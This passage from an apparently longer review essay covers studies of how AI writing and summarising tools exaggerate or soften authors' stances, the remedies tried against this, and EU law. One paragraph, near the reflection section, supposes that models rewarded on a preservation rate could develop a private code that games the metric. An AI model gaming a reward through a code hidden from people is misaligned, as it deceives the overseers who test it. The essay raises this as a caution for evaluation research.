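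A single case like this can show that a certain change is possible and what it looks like. It can also refute a claim that something never happens. For example, the first row of the table would seriously undermine a company's promise that its summaries always kept the speaker's meaning. But one case can't show how common the change is or whether AI causes more of it than people do. Writers also tend to publish the examples that struck them, so summaries that kept the word "kicked" would probably go unreported.

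This case deserves more weight than most anecdotes because larger studies found something similar. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers saw less anger and disgust in paragraphs AI wrote for people than in paragraphs those people wrote themselves. In the long chains run by Ghafouri and Ferrara, disgust was the emotion least likely to be preserved. Those studies measured the tone of a text or the feelings readers saw in it. The testimony suggests that details of who did wrong, and to whom, can disappear along with the anger.

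Researchers could fairly easily turn the exercise into a proper test. They could have several systems summarise the same excerpts many times, sometimes with an instruction to keep any criticism of institutions, and have qualitative researchers summarise the excerpts too. They could then ask readers what each participant was accusing the university of, and participants which summaries they would accept.

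## What has been tried to keep the author's meaning

Researchers have tried warning writers, instructing models, choosing between several drafts, having models check their own work, and listing words to keep. The remedies that changed the text worked better than the one that only warned the writer, but each caused new problems.

### Warning the writer

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on 669 new writers between 25 November and 3 December 2025, using the same models as in their main study (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o). A control group saw no message. The other writers saw one before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between it and their own. Some read that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and others read all four statements.

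Without a warning, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly. Each group had only about 150 to 190 writers, with three paragraphs each. By a rough calculation, the study could have missed a change of five or six percentage points, but probably not a large one.

The warnings were also very general. A writer who reads that AI "tends to" exaggerate opinions doesn't know whether it exaggerated hers, or in which sentence. Röttger and colleagues didn't test a more specific message, such as "Readers will probably think you feel more strongly about this than you said". Such a message might work better, and the software described below could in principle produce one.

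### Telling the model to keep the stance

Their next study, from 16 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, tested two ways to stop the same three models from making writers seem more extreme. It involved 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The models worked from bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration in the main study. Each writer got one paragraph with no remedy, one from a model given an extra instruction, and one that software had selected from several drafts.

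The extra 113-word instruction was not to distort the writer's stance, and it included the explanation that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. Without the instruction, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did, on a scale of 0 to 100. With it, they made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .08), and even if it is real, most of the exaggeration remained.

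This fits the rewriting experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which models shifted people's posts despite a standing instruction to keep their meaning. But the model in Röttger's study couldn't fully follow its instruction, because it had the writer's reasons but not their rating from 0 to 100, so it had to guess how strongly they felt. Writers who rate themselves at 65 and at 95 can easily list the same two reasons for keeping a school open. Adding the rating to the bullet points would be easy to try.

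### Choosing between several drafts

The selection method worked better. It relies on two reward models, which are models that score text so that software can choose between versions. Röttger and colleagues made both by training GPT-4.1 further on readers' ratings from the main study. The method has four steps:

1. The writing model produces two sets of five drafts from the author's bullet points.
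2. One reward model reads each draft and predicts where readers would place its author's stance, from 0 to 100.
3. The other reads only the bullet points and predicts where readers would have placed the author if she had written the paragraph herself. This is the target.
4. The software picks the draft that comes closest to the target in how extreme it seems.

To compare a draft with the target, the software calculates

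δ = |draft's predicted stance − 50| − |target − 50|

δ is positive if the draft would seem more extreme than the author's own paragraph and negative if it would seem more moderate. The software multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if δ is positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then picks the draft with the lowest result. These weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to seeming more extreme (0.688) and more moderate (0.448).

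Here are four invented drafts for a villager whose target is 70:

| Draft | Predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | +15 | 10.3 |
| B | 76 | +6 | 4.1 |
| C | 62 | −8 | 3.6 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The software ranks C above B, although B is closer to the target, because it penalises exaggeration more than understatement. But it would select D, which argues for the other side. The published formula uses only the distance from the middle of the scale, and 30 and 70 are equally far from 50. This may seldom matter in practice, because a model that has the author's reasons will rarely argue against them. Still, models do sometimes reverse a stance, and checking that the draft is on the right side would be easy.

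On average, the selected paragraphs made writers seem 3.4 points more extreme instead of 7.4, a reduction of 54.6%. The method is less dependable for individual writers. On text not used in training, the reward models' predictions were off by an average of 6.15 points for paragraphs and 9.28 for bullet points, about as much as the exaggeration they were meant to remove.

Also, the target is an estimate of the impression the author's own paragraph would have made, which may differ from her view. If she usually sounds less sure than she is, the method will tend to reproduce that.

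### Why people liked the more faithful text less

Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 58.9% of cases without a remedy and in 48.8% with selection. The selected drafts still made writers seem more confident, clearer and more knowledgeable than their own paragraphs did, but the gains in perceived confidence and clarity shrank by about 27%, and the gain in perceived knowledge by about 17%.

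Readers who thought a writer's opinion was extreme also tended to find the writer confident (r = .60) and knowledgeable (r = .28) and the text clear (r = .52). Selection tended to reduce the AI's effect more on qualities that were more strongly correlated with perceived extremity (r = .72).

A system that picks the less extreme of two sentences may also pick the less clear and confident one. For example, "Closing the school would be a mistake" sounds more extreme than "I'm not convinced that closing the school is the right idea", but it also sounds clearer and more confident.

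Röttger and colleagues conclude that the trade-off may be hard to resolve fully, and that developers have little incentive to build less distorting tools until it is resolved. The worry about incentives seems right, because a company that compares two versions of a writing tool by asking users which text they prefer would probably drop the more faithful version.

But the correlations only describe the paragraphs that people and models wrote, and don't rule out a paragraph that is both clear and moderate, such as "I'd slightly prefer to keep the school open, mainly because of the promise." The software selected from ten drafts by stance alone, so it didn't favour the clearest of the moderate ones. A system that also scored clarity might keep more of what writers liked, although no system could make an unsure writer sound more confident and still keep their meaning.

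### Having the model check its own work

In *Stance Drift*, Liu and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o mini, which preserved .570 of stances with the standard prompts. Shuffling the answer options five times and averaging the results gave .569. Having the model name a stance before choosing its letter gave .589. They also had the model compare its answer in each call with what it had received, and revise the answer if the two didn't match. This method, which they call reflection, gave .586.

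Giving the model three worked examples raised the rate only to .573, possibly because the examples illustrated "agree strongly", "disagree strongly" and "neutral", but no moderate view on either side. The rate for "disagree strongly" rose from .784 to .914, while the rate for "disagree" fell from .310 to .200. Examples of mild agreement and disagreement would have been a fairer test, since the model most often got those views wrong.

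Liu and colleagues also tried reflection on GPT-5.4, adding one change at a time. They first used the plain version, then told the model to check its answer as an impartial third party would. Finally, they set its reasoning effort (how much working it does before it answers) to medium.

| GPT-5.4 | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
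| Standard prompts | .996 | .147 | .703 | .136 | .982 | .593 |
| Reflection | .991 | .235 | .699 | .156 | .985 | .613 |
| Reflection as a third party | .978 | .298 | .721 | .244 | .946 | .637 |
| The same, with medium reasoning | .961 | .722 | .607 | .666 | .918 | .775 |

The last step made by far the largest difference. It preserved the two moderate views more often but the other three stances less often. For the invented public described earlier, in which 60% hold a moderate view, it would raise the share of stances preserved from about .42 to about .73.

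With medium reasoning, 39% of neutral stances became support or opposition, up from 28% in the step before. If the council used this configuration, it would get a better idea of the views of mild supporters and opponents, but would count more undecided people as having taken a side.

Without the extra reasoning, the two prompts also raised the share of "agree" stances that came back as disagreement from .076 to .252. The share fell to .010 only when the model did more reasoning. Asking a model to check its work can therefore lead it to reverse a stance it would otherwise have exaggerated.

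Liu and colleagues changed the writing and reading calls together, so we can't tell which improved. If the gain came from better reading, the machine-written paragraph that the neighbour posts would be no more faithful than before, and only a council that used the same model to read it would benefit. They also never tried medium reasoning without the third-party prompt, so the prompt may be unnecessary.

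They suggest that developers could also use the preservation rate as a reward in training. That would give models a direct incentive to keep the author's stance, which training on human preferences doesn't. But two calls to the same model could learn a private code, such as always using "on balance" for mild agreement. The rate would then rise without people understanding the text any better, so testing such a model would require human readers.

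### Listing the words to keep

Researchers have tried to make summaries keep the words that carry a moral judgement. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) assume that journalists choose such words deliberately, or deliberately quote people who use them. One article in their collection quoted campaign groups' harsh criticism of an American climate plan. A summary that reported only that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but would lose the force of their condemnation.

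In one study, researchers used 400 news articles in which people had already marked the words for morally loaded actions and events. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on most of the articles to find such words. They then had Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 summarise each of the remaining 60 articles in up to 200 words, using five kinds of instruction.

Llama 3 70B did best on automatic measures of quality, so only its summaries went to human judges. Members of the public highlighted the passages in an article they considered morally framed, then rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight experts in media and communication rated each summary as a whole, covering 24 articles. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5.

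| Instruction to Llama 3 70B | Marked words kept, on average | Public's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Also preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| First list the moral words yourself, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words that the trained model found | 8.75 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Keep the words that people had marked | 10.02 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

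Both the public and the experts gave their highest ratings to the summaries made with the trained model's list, and the automatic measures showed no real loss of quality. The public's scores rose by only a quarter of a point. The experts' scores rose by more than a point, but more than half of that gain came from just asking the model to preserve the moral framing. The experts also rated too few summaries to distinguish the four better methods reliably.

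Keeping more of the marked words didn't by itself make a summary more faithful. Summaries made with the list people wrote kept the most marked words but were rated slightly lower than those made with the trained model's list. Liscio and colleagues suspect that fitting too many of these words into a summary leaves less room for the main points.

When the experts explained their ratings, they also reported a new kind of error, in which a summary added a moral judgement to a neutral passage. This error accounted for 23% of their remarks about summaries from the model that listed the words itself, 14% for the model told only to preserve the framing, and 2% when the list came from the trained model. A worse list can't fully explain the error, because the figure was 17% when people made the list. Perhaps asking a model to attend to morality leads it to add moral judgements.

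This method would probably keep the word "betrayal" in the man's letter to the council, but it might not keep his condition about enrolment, because the condition contains no moral words. Losing it would change how a councillor counted his letter.

### Quoting the author

One way to keep somebody's words is to quote them. In Liscio and colleagues' test articles, quotations made up 9% of the text but contained 16% of the morally loaded words. Plain summaries included an average of 1.15 quotations, while summaries from the three methods that listed words to keep averaged between 3.3 and 4.0, close to the articles' 4.27.

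The public gave above-average ratings to passages where a summary kept a moral word from a quotation. But those ratings were no higher than the ratings for passages where the summary kept any moral word, so quotation marks may add little to how well a summary conveys a judgement.

Quotations also show whose judgement it is. Software can check whether a quoted phrase appears in the letter much more easily than it can check whether a paraphrase is fair. But quoting doesn't prevent bad selection. A digest that quoted only "not efficient" from the woman's letter would use her exact words and still misreport which side she was on.

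### Changing what the writer sees

A writing tool can also make it easier for writers to notice what it contributes. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that suggests one short sentence at a time, and only when the writer clicks a button. The suggestion appears in light grey. If the writer accepts it, it turns black like the rest of the text, and the writer can still edit it.

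In one study, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same kind of system given the persona of a writing coach called Emma. For half of the participants, the system imitated the style of a sample of their earlier writing.

People rated the AI-assisted texts as less their own than the email, by about 1.0 point for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since an email might feel more personal than a proposal regardless of who helps with it. All the AI conditions used grey text for suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether the grey text helped.

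The researchers assigned style imitation at random, so its effect is clearer. It raised people's feeling of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of suggested text they used by about five percentage points.

Giving a model samples of a writer's prose may make her more comfortable with the text it helps produce, but the text may be less faithful to her views. The model can learn her style from an old cover letter, but not what she would give up for a village school. If the suggestions sound like her, she may be less likely to notice one that goes further than she would. Zhang and colleagues measured how people felt about their texts, not whether readers understood their views, so their results can't show whether fidelity suffers.

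Authors might not reject changes that alter their meaning, even if a tool marks each change, as LinkedIn's Post Proofreader does. The writers in Röttger's study rarely edited, even when the researchers asked them to.

### Asking the author

A system could also ask the writer about anything the text leaves open. For example, it could ask the woman, "Do you want higher taxes, or would you just put up with them?" and use her answer in the rewrite.

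No trial seems to have compared the fidelity of AI texts written with and without such questions, but some work with groups is encouraging. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority's views gained weight after group members criticised the first draft. On the Habermolt website, agents wrote more distinctive opinions after interviewing their users about a topic than when they worked from stored notes, although that comparison was small.

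The system's questions can also influence an author's views. An author who hadn't thought about taxes until the system asked may form a view on the spot, and wording such as "just put up with" may nudge her towards one answer. A trial would therefore need to record people's views before the system asks any questions, then have readers judge the finished texts. It should also count how many people give up and paste their letter into a tool that asks no questions.

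### Rules that developers set

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published general rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026). OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which the company calls its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

Documents like these let outsiders hold a company to its stated aims, but they aren't evidence of what its models do. In Röttger's study, a specific instruction in the request to keep the writer's stance made little difference. A general rule would probably do better only if the company also trained and tested its models on it. Anthropic also notes that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit its constitution. The company that builds a writing tool can also add its own instructions, as X did with Grok.

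### Whether European law fills the gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law leaves a severe gap in accountability because it does not prohibit models from slanting what people write. They examine the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines.

| Provision | What it requires | Why they think it falls short |
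|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document their testing and tell other developers about the models' limits | It's unclear whether they must test for slanted rewriting |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Slanted rewriting probably doesn't count as one |
| AI Act, Annex III | Strict safeguards for systems intended to influence votes | Writing tools aren't intended for that |
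| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations must disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest | It will rarely apply to platforms |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess systemic risks, which they must also reduce | It's unclear whether judges would count slanted rewriting |

The paper's statement that the AI Act isn't yet in force is out of date. The Act has been in force since August 2024, with different duties starting at different times. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the strict safeguards for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

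Tsirtsis and colleagues are probably right on their main point, that none of these provisions clearly requires an AI system to preserve an author's meaning. The duty to disclose comes closest to covering the council's case, because a digest of residents' letters plausibly informs the public on a matter of public interest. But the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the council might not need a label if a clerk read the digest through before publishing it. Even with a label, residents would learn only that a machine wrote the digest and wouldn't know if it had misreported them.

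Their own analysis doesn't fully support their claim that existing law is "powerless". They doubt that biased output would count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, but they quote the Act's introductory text, whose examples of such risks include "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". A regulator could at least argue that this covers a model that shifts millions of posts towards one side, though the passage may be mainly about discrimination against groups of people.

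The Digital Services Act looks more promising still. By their account, the systemic risks it covers include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They object that misinformation has to be false or misleading, which a slanted rewrite needn't be, but harm to civic discourse is a separate item on the list and, as they describe it, doesn't depend on anything being false. They accept that researchers still need to establish that slanted rewriting causes such harm, so the gap is at least partly in the evidence rather than the law. The Act's duties on systemic risks also apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so they might cover a rewriting button on LinkedIn but not a council's own summarising software.

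Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU would enforce these rules, since large technology companies oppose them and X has long breached the Digital Services Act. However, the EU has fined X €120 million for breaking the act.

Article 40 of the same Act could help to produce the missing evidence. It requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. If that data included users' drafts alongside the rewritten posts they published, researchers could measure how a real tool changed the opinions people expressed, instead of having to imitate the tool. But they would have to persuade a platform or a regulator that slanted rewriting might be a systemic risk before they had the data to show it.
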